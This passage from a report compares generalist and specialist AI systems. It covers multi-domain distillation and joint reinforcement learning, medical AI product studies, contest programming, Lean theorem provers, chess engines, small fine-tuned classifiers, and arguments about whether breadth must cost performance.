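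The advantage in mathematics is also uneven. The researchers published results for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, with 64 attempts per problem. The joint model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12, worse on nine and equally well on nine. Four problems account for its whole lead, including one on which its success rate rose from 5% to 55%. Across the other 26, it was slightly worse than the specialist.

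Joint training may also have damaged an ability that the nine tests don't measure. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether that reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. The joint model scored 58.1 on average, compared with 83.3 for the model before reinforcement learning and 81.0 for the distilled model. However, the scoring counted any reply without a readable verdict as a "no", so badly formatted replies could account for part of the drop.

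### When joint training does worse

Ma and colleagues found that joint training performed worse than the specialists. They used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and three domains, which were mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They scored each domain on a scale where the starting model is 0% and that domain's specialist is 100%, then averaged the three scores.

| Way of combining the domains | Share of the specialists' gains kept |
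|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 94% |
| Joint reinforcement learning | 88% |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes | 86% |
| Imitating the specialists' written answers | 82% |
| Training on one domain after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

In Ma and colleagues' study, breadth lowered scores by an average of 1.7 ordinary test points with joint training and 0.9 with distillation. Both losses are small, but *To Mix or To Merge* found average gains. The choice of domains may explain part of the disagreement. *To Mix or To Merge* combined mathematics with science and competitive programming, which call for similar reasoning, while Ma and colleagues included software engineering and instruction following, which probably help a model less with mathematics. The models also differed in size, and chance variation between training runs could easily account for a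 difference of one point.

Distillation had higher final scores than joint training in both studies, though only slightly in *To Mix or To Merge*. Ma and colleagues also report that distillation approached the specialists' level after about 25,000 to 30,000 examples in two domains, whereas joint training needed 150,000 or more. Those counts exclude the examples used to train the specialists, so they don't mean that distillation needs less training overall. Distillation's practical advantage is that teams can train their specialists at the same time, each with its own settings, and retrain one without retraining the others.

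### MiMo-V2-Flash against its teachers

Xiaomi published twelve comparisons between MiMo-V2-Flash and the best teacher for each test. MiMo-V2-Flash scored anywhere from 4.1 points higher to 6.3 points lower than the teacher. In five of the comparisons, the "best teacher" was the student itself before distillation, so they show whether distillation damaged existing skills, not the cost of breadth. Results on those five were mixed, with one part of a chat test rising by 4.1 points and its creative-writing part falling by 3.9.

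The other seven compare the combined model with a real specialist:

| Test | Before distillation | Specialist | Combined model | Difference from specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | +0.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | +1.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | +0.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
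| Tau2-Bench (using tools) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

On average, the combined model scores 0.5 points below the specialists, but without BrowseComp it would score about half a point above them. On that test, it gained less than a third of the specialist's advantage. The BrowseComp specialist was also the only one of the seven trained by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, which may have made its behavior harder for the combined model to learn.

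Ma and colleagues later published results for the same model that leave out BrowseComp and add IFBench, where the combined model scored 2.2 points below its specialist. With both tests included, the combined model trails the specialists by an average of 0.7 points. A single test can evidently change whether the combined model comes out ahead or behind, so these figures are better evidence for a small loss or none than for any exact number.

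The small wins over specialists aren't necessarily transfer either. Xiaomi's extra reward for correct answers gave the student a way to improve beyond its teachers' advice. Other methods have produced similar wins, though. In *Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the student also learns to match the specialists' hidden states, the numbers inside the network from which it computes its predictions. This student beat the best teacher of its own size on most tests. When the researchers trained a student on hidden states alone, training collapsed if single updates mixed several domains but remained stable if each update used one domain.

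### Specialists for images, and the cost of narrowness

Chang and colleagues tested the approach on a 30-billion-parameter text-and-image model in November 2026. Their specialists covered five domains: science and mathematics (STEM); general questions about pictures; documents and charts; finding items on computer screens; and spatial tasks relevant to robots. The best specialist scores in the five domains averaged 70.9, and the combined model averaged 69.8, or 1.1 points lower. The combined model scored 1.4 to 1.9 points below the best specialist in four domains and 1.1 points above it on spatial tasks.

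The combined model beat the spatial specialist in the spatial domain because that specialist wasn't the best at every spatial test. On TreeBench, for example, the spatial specialist scored 44.2, while the specialist in general picture questions scored 48.6 and the combined model scored 48.4. A generalist can therefore beat the specialist for a domain by drawing on skills that another specialist learned.

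A model fine-tuned on pooled data from all five domains averaged 65.9, five points behind the specialists. That gap overstates the harm from pooling, because every specialist also had reinforcement learning and the pooled model had none. After 50 updates of distillation, the pooled model reached 69.0. Chang and colleagues got their best result by averaging the specialists' changes before distillation. The merged model scored 67.6 with no further training, about what the original model reached after 200 updates of distillation. Averaging worked much better here than for Ma and colleagues, perhaps because two of the five specialists had already trained on all five domains.

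The other three specialists trained only on their own domains, and they show what a model can lose by specialising. The table gives the original model's scores, then the change in points for these three specialists and the combined model.

| Model | STEM | General pictures | Documents | Screens | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (score) | 58.3 | 58.2 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| STEM specialist | +14.6 | +3.8 | +5.7 | −35.4 | +0.5 |
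| General-picture specialist | +4.8 | +8.2 | −15.2 | +9.1 | +1.4 |
| Spatial specialist | −7.7 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +8.7 | +5.0 |
| Combined model | +12.7 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +27.0 | +6.1 |

The STEM specialist's score on screen tasks fell from 51.3 to 15.9. We can call this loss the cost of narrowness: how much worse a model becomes at other tasks when it trains for one. If $S_i(\text{start})$ is the general model's score on task $i$, and the specialist trained for a different task $j$, the cost is

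$$\text{cost of narrowness}_{j,i} = S_i(\text{start}) - S_i(\text{specialist for } j).$$

The STEM specialist's loss on screen tasks was 35.4 points, more than 30 times the average cost of breadth in the same study. Its average over all five domains was 56.0, below the original model's 58.1, even though it had improved in four of them.

Nine of the twelve results outside the three specialists' own domains went up, and large losses were rare. In a screen task, the model has to locate a particular button or icon, so the STEM specialist may have lost the habit of answering in the required form, as with the misplaced habits from geometry and FrozenLake. Briefly retraining it on screen tasks would test this.

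Narrow training did almost no such harm in *To Mix or To Merge*. Of the five specialists' 36 results on tests outside their own domains, only three were lower than before reinforcement learning, each by less than a point. Those specialists had gone through the same broad fine-tuning and then trained only by reinforcement learning, while the three image specialists also imitated examples from their own domains. In earlier experiments with mathematics, imitation was more likely to harm other skills, at least when it stopped early, so this difference in training is a plausible cause of the different results. The image tasks were probably also less alike than the text tasks.

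### The order of training

Developers can also train one model on each domain in turn, but the result depends heavily on the order. In February 2026, *When Domains Interact* reported training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning on 5,000 problems per domain. Training on mathematics and then science gave scores of 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. The reverse order gave 78% and 25%. The differences were larger with three domains.

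| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate specialists | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

Testing only the worst training order would have suggested that breadth lowers performance by 13 points, but the same model beat the specialists by two points when trained on all three domains together.

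Forgetting explains part of this. Training on mathematics after science erased nearly half of the model's gains in science. But in the worst order, logic came last and still ended 24 points below the specialist's score. Earlier training can evidently make a later subject harder to learn, perhaps because the model is already adapted to the earlier one.

Ma and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem when they trained one model on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. The model kept 98% of the specialist's gain in instruction following but only 57% in mathematics, where its performance fell during the software stage. Training separate specialists avoids the problem because each starts from the same model, so no domain is trained before another.

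### Specialists first for computer use

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAgent* that training specialists first could produce a better generalist. They trained agents to operate five programs, including the code editor VS Code and the image editor GIMP, by viewing screenshots and using a mouse and keyboard. The agents started from a 7-billion-parameter model that completed 11.3% of the test tasks.

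Five specialists, one per program, reached an average of 32.2%. A generalist trained on all five programs together reached 30.6%, 1.6 points lower, although it did slightly better than the GIMP specialist in that program. The researchers then collected 3,500 recordings of the specialists' successful attempts and trained a new generalist to imitate them. This generalist reached 27.9% after imitation alone. After another round of reinforcement learning on all five programs, it reached 34.5% and beat each specialist in its own program.

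The amounts of training aren't matched, because the final generalist benefited from all of the specialists' training and then had an extra round of its own. Sun and colleagues stopped training the specialists after three rounds because their scores had levelled off, so another round might not have helped them much. But nobody tested that, or gave the direct generalist as much extra training. The result supports specialising first as a training strategy, but it is weaker evidence that breadth itself made the final model better.

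### Specialists that began as generalists

All of these specialists had broad training before they specialised. MiMo-V2-Flash, for instance, had learned from 27 trillion tokens of varied data before Xiaomi trained any of its teachers. The mathematics specialist therefore kept most of what the model had learned about language, programming and other subjects, and some of that knowledge probably helped it with mathematics. A specialist without broad training might do better or worse.

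The experiments measure how much performance a model loses by staying broad in the last stages of training. To measure the loss from broad pre-training as well, developers would have to train another model of the same size from random weights, on data chosen for one domain, with the same total computation. Some domains, such as mathematics, may not have enough suitable text to do this without repeating it many times.

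These studies use specialists of the same size as the generalist, so they also don't test whether a smaller specialist could do the same work for less. A model that only has to do mathematics might need far fewer parameters and so cost less to run. Because the specialists tested cost about as much per token as the generalist, a tie in test scores favours the generalist for anyone who needs more than one domain.

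## General language models against systems built for one field

The experiments with combined specialists compared models of equal size that had started from the same weights. Comparisons between a general language model and a system built for medicine, programming or chess are rarely so well matched. The two systems usually differ in size, age, training data and tools, so a win for either may have little to do with breadth. These comparisons still help show whether a system for one field is worth building or buying, and the answer varies by field. General models have caught up in contest programming and formal mathematics, results for medical tools are mixed across studies, and narrow systems remain far ahead in chess.

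The specialists in these comparisons are narrow systems such as chess engines, general models fine-tuned for one field, and specialised products. A specialised product is a tool sold for one field. It may contain a general model with no extra training, along with a search engine, written instructions and a list of approved sources.

### General models against two medical products

On June 12, 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Both products look up medical sources and base their answers on what they find (retrieval-augmented generation). Their makers don't disclose which language models they use or how they trained them, so outsiders can't tell which resources differed between these products and the general models.

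The researchers, from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin, used three tests. MedQA supplied 500 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. HealthBench, a set of health conversations from OpenAI, supplied 500 prompts, along with doctors' criteria for grading the answers. The third test used 100 real queries that clinicians had entered into NYU Langone's private version of GPT. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to these queries without knowing which system had written them. Each answer received scores from three of them, on a scale of 1 to 4, for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity.

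The exam and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the clinicians' ratings come from the researchers' replies in the journal's *Peer Review File*. The researchers added Google's AI-written search summaries to the last test because clinicians often see them.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Clinicians' rating (1 to 4) |
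|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

Every general model beat both products on every test, although Claude's lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA was only three questions out of 500. All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the products. They agreed much less about individual answers, but their ratings were within one point of each other about 90% of the time.

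OpenEvidence trailed the general models mostly on clarity, where it averaged 2.84, while its correctness was comparable to theirs. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. The clinicians found no significant differences in how often the systems gave harmful or invented information.

### The reviewers' criticisms and the dispute

The first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) involved no clinicians and tested older general models on only MedQA and HealthBench. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, that an OpenAI model was the only grader, and that another OpenAI model had come first. The reviewer also noted that both public tests could have been in the general models' training data. The researchers had submitted questions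 to the clinical tools through a web browser but to the general models through an API, a direct connection between programs. The two routes can differ in hidden instructions and answer length.

The researchers responded by adding the clinicians' test and replacing the single grader with a panel of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same models they were testing. The reviewer still found the grading circular and wanted the clinicians' ratings to be the main evidence, with HealthBench as a supplement. That seems right, and weighing the evidence this way makes the general models' lead look smaller, because their largest margins were on HealthBench.

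*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the study and apologise publicly. The company alleged that the test data were contaminated and that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said they had asked for API access to build a competing product and published the paper after being refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, stood by the results and said the authors had disclosed their interests as the journal required. UpToDate called the sample limited and impossible to reproduce. The researchers had released their rating scale and some sample questions, but not all 100 queries.

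The 100 queries had never been public, so contamination can't explain the clinicians' ratings. The raters didn't know which system they were rating, so a conflict of interest could hardly have influenced them, but it could have influenced the choice of queries. Even an impartial choice would have favoured one side somewhat, because all the queries came from people who had decided to ask GPT.

### A second study with the opposite result

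Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the study appeared. That group's preprint, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), came out within two weeks. In it, 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. Each physician judged questions from their own specialty and didn't know which systems had written the answers. The table gives each system's "win difference", the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

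| | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence supplied the questions for this study, helped plan the data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians. None of the authors works for the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. Of the 12,000 physicians who got the email, 1.2% completed the survey, so the raters may not be typical.

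Neither account ownership nor answer length explains OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy well. Physicians without an OpenEvidence account also rated it most accurate, with a win difference of 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 among account holders. OpenEvidence also led on accuracy when its answer was the shorter of the two. Length probably helps explain GPT-5.5's last place. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and its accuracy result rose to +2.1 when its answer was longer.

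Each study took its real questions from users of the kind of system that won. Oermann says that NYU's doctors tended to ask GPT short questions, while those from OpenEvidence were far longer. But the choice of questions can't fully explain the conflicting results, because the studies also disagree about HealthBench. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence trailed every general model on HealthBench by more than 14 points. Yet on 187 HealthBench questions, Feng and colleagues' physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answers, with a win difference of 14.1 points for accuracy.

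AI models graded answers against fixed criteria in one study, while physicians compared answers side by side in the other. AI graders can be biased. When Feng and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to judge the same pairs of answers, it strongly favoured its own. The studies also tested different versions of the systems, and the researchers accessed OpenEvidence through a browser in the NYU study and through an API in the later one.

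### A third study, with questions from neither side

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test built from questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. It has 100 cases, plus ten variants of each with irrelevant details changed. For every case, specialists rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. A system makes a severe error if it recommends a very harmful action or leaves out a vital one.

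The current version of the study, from July 2026, covers 20 recent language models and four clinical products, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. Palmer reports that the clinical products made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have counted as a severe error in 37% of cases.

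This is probably the fairest of the three comparisons, because the questions didn't come from users of either kind of system and the researchers tested both kinds through APIs. They also tested a small subset manually, and every product with both results scored lower manually than through its API. The two tests took place at different times, but the gap still suggests that testing through a browser put the clinical tools at a disadvantage in the NYU study.

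Instructions accounted for some of the clinical products' lead over the general models. When Wu and colleagues told the systems to give complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical products got worse, probably because the products already had carefully written instructions of their own. The products stayed ahead as a group, but the test was now partly measuring how well each system had been set up.

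### Why these contests say little about breadth

A medical product's score depends on its language model, any medical training that model has had, the sources it searches, and its instructions. Suppose its model would score 70 on its own, medical training adds 3 points, and a good medical search engine adds 4. The product then scores 77, which is 3 points below a newer general model that scores 80, even though both additions raised its score.

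The specialist product may itself run on a general model. *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), by Doximity, which sells a competing tool, found that physicians often saw little difference between tools' answers. It calls this unsurprising because the tools rely on comparable underlying language models. If so, some of these comparisons are between two general models, one of which has better medical sources. To measure the cost of breadth, researchers would have to train a copy of one model further on medicine, then compare it with the original using the same search engine and instructions.

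The products also change quickly. In September 2026, TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reported that OpenEvidence's new Darwin model had correctly answered all 660 questions in the company's MedQA test. Claude Fable 5 missed about two, Gemini 3.7 Flash five and GPT-5.6 Sol six. These are OpenEvidence's own results, and they mainly show that MedQA can no longer separate the best systems. Darwin also led on three harder tests, including NOHARM, but it was available only as a research preview for selected partners.

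MedGemma, which Google fine-tuned from its general model Gemma 3, gives more direct evidence about training a model's weights for one field. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma scored only slightly lower on general tests than Gemma models of the same size without the medical training. On medical images, it beat much larger general models. Its smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, cost a five-hundredth as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison.

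MedGemma does well against the largest general models on narrow questions and less well on open-ended ones. In *PsychiatryBench* it averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and beat nearly all the general models at assigning specific diagnoses. But it scored 81.7% on writing treatment plans, a kind of task on which the best general models reached about 96%. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, because the general models were often newer and had far more training.

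### Contest programming

OpenAI compared specialised and general systems within one family of models, which removes some of these differences. In 2024 it made a specialist for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The specialist, o1-ioi, was a fine-tuned model with a hand-designed procedure around it. OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning of its general model o1, now with an emphasis on hard programming problems. Engineers then wrote a method for choosing which of its programs to submit:

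1. The model writes 10,000 programs for each part of a problem.
2. It also writes test inputs, and software groups together the programs that give the same outputs.
3. A scoring formula ranks the groups, using a learned estimate of quality and the results of the tests.
4. The system submits up to 50 programs, the limit for human contestants.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares this system with an early version of o3, OpenAI's next general model, using ratings from the contest site Codeforces.

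| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi, full selection method | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Specialising o1 for programming contests raised its rating by 541 points, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the method for choosing which programs to submit. o3 then scored another 510 points higher without any of the contest-specific additions. On the 2024 IOI problems, the specialised model, o1-ioi, scored 213 points, while o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. For o3, OpenAI sampled about 1,000 programs per problem and simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate.

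The specialist, o1-ioi, generated at least ten times as many programs as o3, while o3 had much more reinforcement learning and, for the IOI test, newer training data. The result therefore doesn't rule out that o3 lost some performance by being general. OpenAI didn't report results for a version of o3 with extra contest training, but o1-ioi's improvement over o1 suggests that such a version might have done better still.

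The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi shows how quickly a hand-built advantage can become obsolete. During training, o3 learned to write a slow but reliable program and check its fast program against it, which replaced part of what engineers had designed for o1-ioi. The next general model may therefore beat a specialised version of the current one.

### From geometry programs to general provers

AI systems for mathematics moved from narrow designs towards general ones in about two years. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) was narrow. Its language model, trained only on geometry, suggested useful additions to a diagram, such as a new point or line, and a separate program used fixed rules to work out what followed. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) contrasts this design with systems based on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Lean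 can express almost any mathematics, so a system that writes Lean isn't confined to one branch.

DeepMind's AlphaProof was the first prominent system of that kind. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that DeepMind fine-tuned its general model Gemini to translate about a million ordinary problems into Lean. AlphaProof then learned to prove such statements by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its attempts. For a very hard problem, it generates many variants and trains on them before trying the original again. AlphaProof is still a specialist because it only proves theorems, but a general model helped produce its training data. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind used a new version of AlphaGeometry for the geometry problem.

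Later systems rely more heavily on general language models. The results below are from *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). The Putnam is a difficult contest for North American university students.

| System | How general it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | Trained to prove statements in Lean | Silver-medal level, IMO 2024 |
| Aristotle | Fine-tuned for proof search, with a separate stage of informal reasoning | Gold-medal level, IMO 2025 |
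| Seed-Prover 1.5 | Language model trained to use Lean and other tools | 11 of 12 problems, Putnam 2025 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | General model with tools for Lean | 12 of 12, Putnam 2025 |

With the right tools, *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) solved all 12 problems, even though its language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had no special training as a prover. This matched the result of AxiomProver, a system from a company devoted to mathematics. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a language-model agent that works at Olympiad level in geometry, AlphaGeometry's field, although it needed reinforcement learning on geometry to reach that level.

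None of these comparisons equalised the computation used on each problem, and a test on which two systems score 100% can't show which is better. Results on research problems are harder to compare because people often help the systems. Numina-Lean-Agent, for example, worked with two human experts to formalise a theorem in analysis, while Aristotle and AxiomProver have formalised solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

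### Where narrow systems still lead

Chess engines are still far stronger than general language models. The table combines ratings from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) and *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). The first two ratings come from matches between computers, so they aren't comparable with the rest, which are on or close to the scale for fast games on the website Lichess.

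| Player | Kind of system | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Narrow, with search | 3652 (computer list) |
| Leela Chess Zero | Narrow, with search | 3444 (computer list) |
| DeepMind's chess transformer | Narrow, without search | 2895 |
| Median grandmaster | Human | 2730 |
| QUEEN | Language model joined to a chess network | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | General model | 2071 |

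At these ratings, Gemini's expected score against DeepMind's chess transformer is about 2%, even though the transformer doesn't look ahead. General models have improved quickly, though. In December 2025, *LLM CHESS* (2025) found only one model, OpenAI's o3, that played better than the average Chess.com user. By February 2026, two Gemini models were well ahead of the other language models tested in *Game Arena* (2026), mostly because they played better after the opening.

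A general model's training text includes some chess, but far less than AlphaZero's millions of practice games, and the model has to reason about the board in words. Because the amounts of practice are so unequal, the difference in chess ability doesn't measure how much breadth hurts performance. Nobody has trained a general model on as much chess as an engine gets and checked how much of the gap remains.

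Narrow systems also include DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the hurricane model that DeepMind published in *Nature* in August 2026. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures and the genetic sequences of related proteins, while the hurricane model learned from decades of weather data and records of past storms. Researchers normally compare these systems with other methods for the same job, such as physics-based weather models, rather than with chatbots. Their success shows that narrow training works very well in these fields, but we can't infer from it how a general model with the same data would do.

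Specialist systems in these fields have plenty of training data, because a computer can generate unlimited chess games and scientists have collected large, consistent records of proteins and weather. The inputs are boards, molecular sequences and measurements on a grid, so skill with language is of limited help. Speed also matters, because a chess engine plays better when it can examine more positions, and forecasters want many possible storm tracks before the storm arrives.

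Narrow systems seem most likely to keep their lead where a computer can check millions of attempts automatically and training on broad text teaches little that is useful for the task. Automatic checking alone can't explain the lead, because contest programming and Lean also allow it, and general models have caught up there. But programs and proofs are text, and general models have been trained on a great deal of both.

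### Can a general model borrow the skill?

A general model could play excellent chess by sending each position to Stockfish and repeating the answer. This would serve someone who only wants good moves as well as Stockfish does, apart from a small delay. It wouldn't show that the general model had learned chess in its own weights, so it wouldn't be evidence about whether breadth makes a model worse at individual tasks. The combination resembles a system that switches between ten specialists, which Legg and Hutter's definition would count as one capable agent.

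How much credit a general model deserves for work done with a specialist tool depends on what the tool does. Lean checks whether Numina-Lean-Agent's proofs are valid, but the language model still has to find them, so most of the credit belongs to the general model. A model that used Stockfish to play chess would get its moves from the tool. One way to distinguish these cases is to give the same tool to a weak model. With Stockfish, it would play as well as a strong model, but Lean would mostly reject its proofs.

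QUEEN, in the table above, is an intermediate case. Bhaskar and colleagues connected a narrow 240-million-parameter chess network from the Leela project to a general language model with about 3 billion parameters. They first froze both and trained only the connections between them, using questions about where pieces stood, which moves were legal and what the board would look like several moves later. They then had the combined model analyse the positions after its most promising moves and merge those analyses into one explanation, and trained it to produce that explanation directly. They used Stockfish to help identify bad moves.

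Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's rating from 1782 to 2697, about 500 points above Gemini, a much larger model. QUEEN can also explain its moves in fluent English, which neither Leela nor Stockfish can do. This is an advantage of combining the two kinds of system, but the chess knowledge came mainly from the narrow systems, and QUEEN is itself a chess specialist.

A general model can also build a narrow system. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) describes chess engines written by AI coding agents. The best reached a rating of about 2100, while top engines are above 3500 on the computer list. Two of the agent-written engines beat Rustic, a solid engine by a human programmer. The experimenters stopped when progress levelled off under a reasonable budget and never asked the agents for grandmaster strength, so 2100 isn't a limit on what such agents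 can do. In this case the general model deserves the credit for the engine's strength, even if the model couldn't play at that level without the engine.

### Small models for one routine task

Many organisations need an AI system to do one simple task thousands of times a day, such as sorting documents. A small fine-tuned model can often do this as well as a large general one. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* reports that MacBERT, a fine-tuned language model with 100 million parameters, sorted patients' online hospital requests better than both the general Qwen2.5-7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II, each roughly 70 times its size.

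The paper acknowledges that the comparison was unequal, because MacBERT had trained on the hospital's own records and the larger models received no examples. The hospital's categories follow its administrative rules, which a model can't infer from medical knowledge. The medical model had far more medical knowledge than MacBERT but still did poorly, which supports this explanation. A large model with the same training might well have matched MacBERT, but each request would have cost much more to process.

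The pattern is similar for regulatory documents. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop, in *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, report that their company's small model beat the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 16 percentage points at classifying documents about money laundering, at an eightieth of the cost. They call this a 38% relative gain, which implies scores of roughly 42% for Gemini and 58% for the small model. For documents about cryptocurrency, the implied scores are about 29% and 50%. The small model was clearly better, but a person would still have to check its work. The study is a white paper by the model's makers, so an independent test would be more convincing.

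As with the small vision models, savings on running costs can cover the cost of specialised training. At an eightieth of the general model's cost per document, the specialised model recovers a training cost equal to 100,000 uses of the general model after about 101,000 documents. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop estimate that their model can process 250,000 pages a day on one graphics processor. For a large archive, labelling enough examples will therefore probably cost more than running the model.

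The small model's advantage also depends on the categories staying the same. A version trained on several kinds of regulation scored only 0.38 out of 1 on sets of categories it wasn't trained on, compared with 0.31 for the general model it was built from. An organisation whose categories change often would have to keep collecting examples and retraining the small model, but could give a general model new written instructions the same day.

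## Whether breadth must cost effectiveness: the theoretical arguments

Generalists have done much worse than specialists on Atari games, but most language models made by combining specialists have scored within about two points of those specialists. We can't tell from such measurements whether some loss is unavoidable. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026) argue on general grounds that it is. Each of their premises is partly true, but together the premises don't show that a generalist must do noticeably worse.

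### The case for specialisation

We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. No single method is best on every problem.
2. Energy, computation and memory are finite.
3. Tasks that share a system compete for its resources, so training on one can make the system worse at another.
4. A specialist will therefore beat a generalist on the specialist's own task.

Goldfeder and colleagues add support from biology and economics. Organisms suited to many environments never have the ideal traits for any one of them, and companies that fall short of their market's standard disappear. In AI, they imagine a system that has to fold both proteins and laundry. They expect it to do worse than a specialist at each task, unless it contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one.

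More broadly, they want to replace artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns something new. They say that specialising in a wide range of tasks requires generic knowledge, so their proposal depends on transfer. They reject the idea that one finished system could be the best at everything, but this position is compatible with training systems broadly.

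### Hassabis's objection

In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected to LeCun's claim that human intelligence isn't general, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universally intelligent system would act well in every environment a computer could simulate, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. A general one only has to be able to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis thinks human brains are general in this sense, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory).

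Goldfeder and colleagues reply that humans are neither universal nor general. They doubt that a brain is equivalent to a Turing machine, but say that even if it were, people have finite time, memory and attention and could handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever, plays badly by computer standards. In their view, people feel general because they can't see their own blind spots.

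A count supports the reply. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every possible input of 44 bits must specify $2^{44}$ answers, or about 17.6 trillion. A network with a trillion weights of 16 bits each stores only 16 trillion bits, so it can't represent most such rules. But a specialist of the same size has the same limit, and nearly all of these rules are patternless lists of answers that nobody needs to learn. The count therefore shows that no finite system can learn everything, but not whether one system can master all the tasks people care about.

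Hassabis's point doesn't settle that either, because his definition allows the learner as much time, memory and data as it needs, while measuring the cost of breadth means comparing systems on a stated budget.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem says

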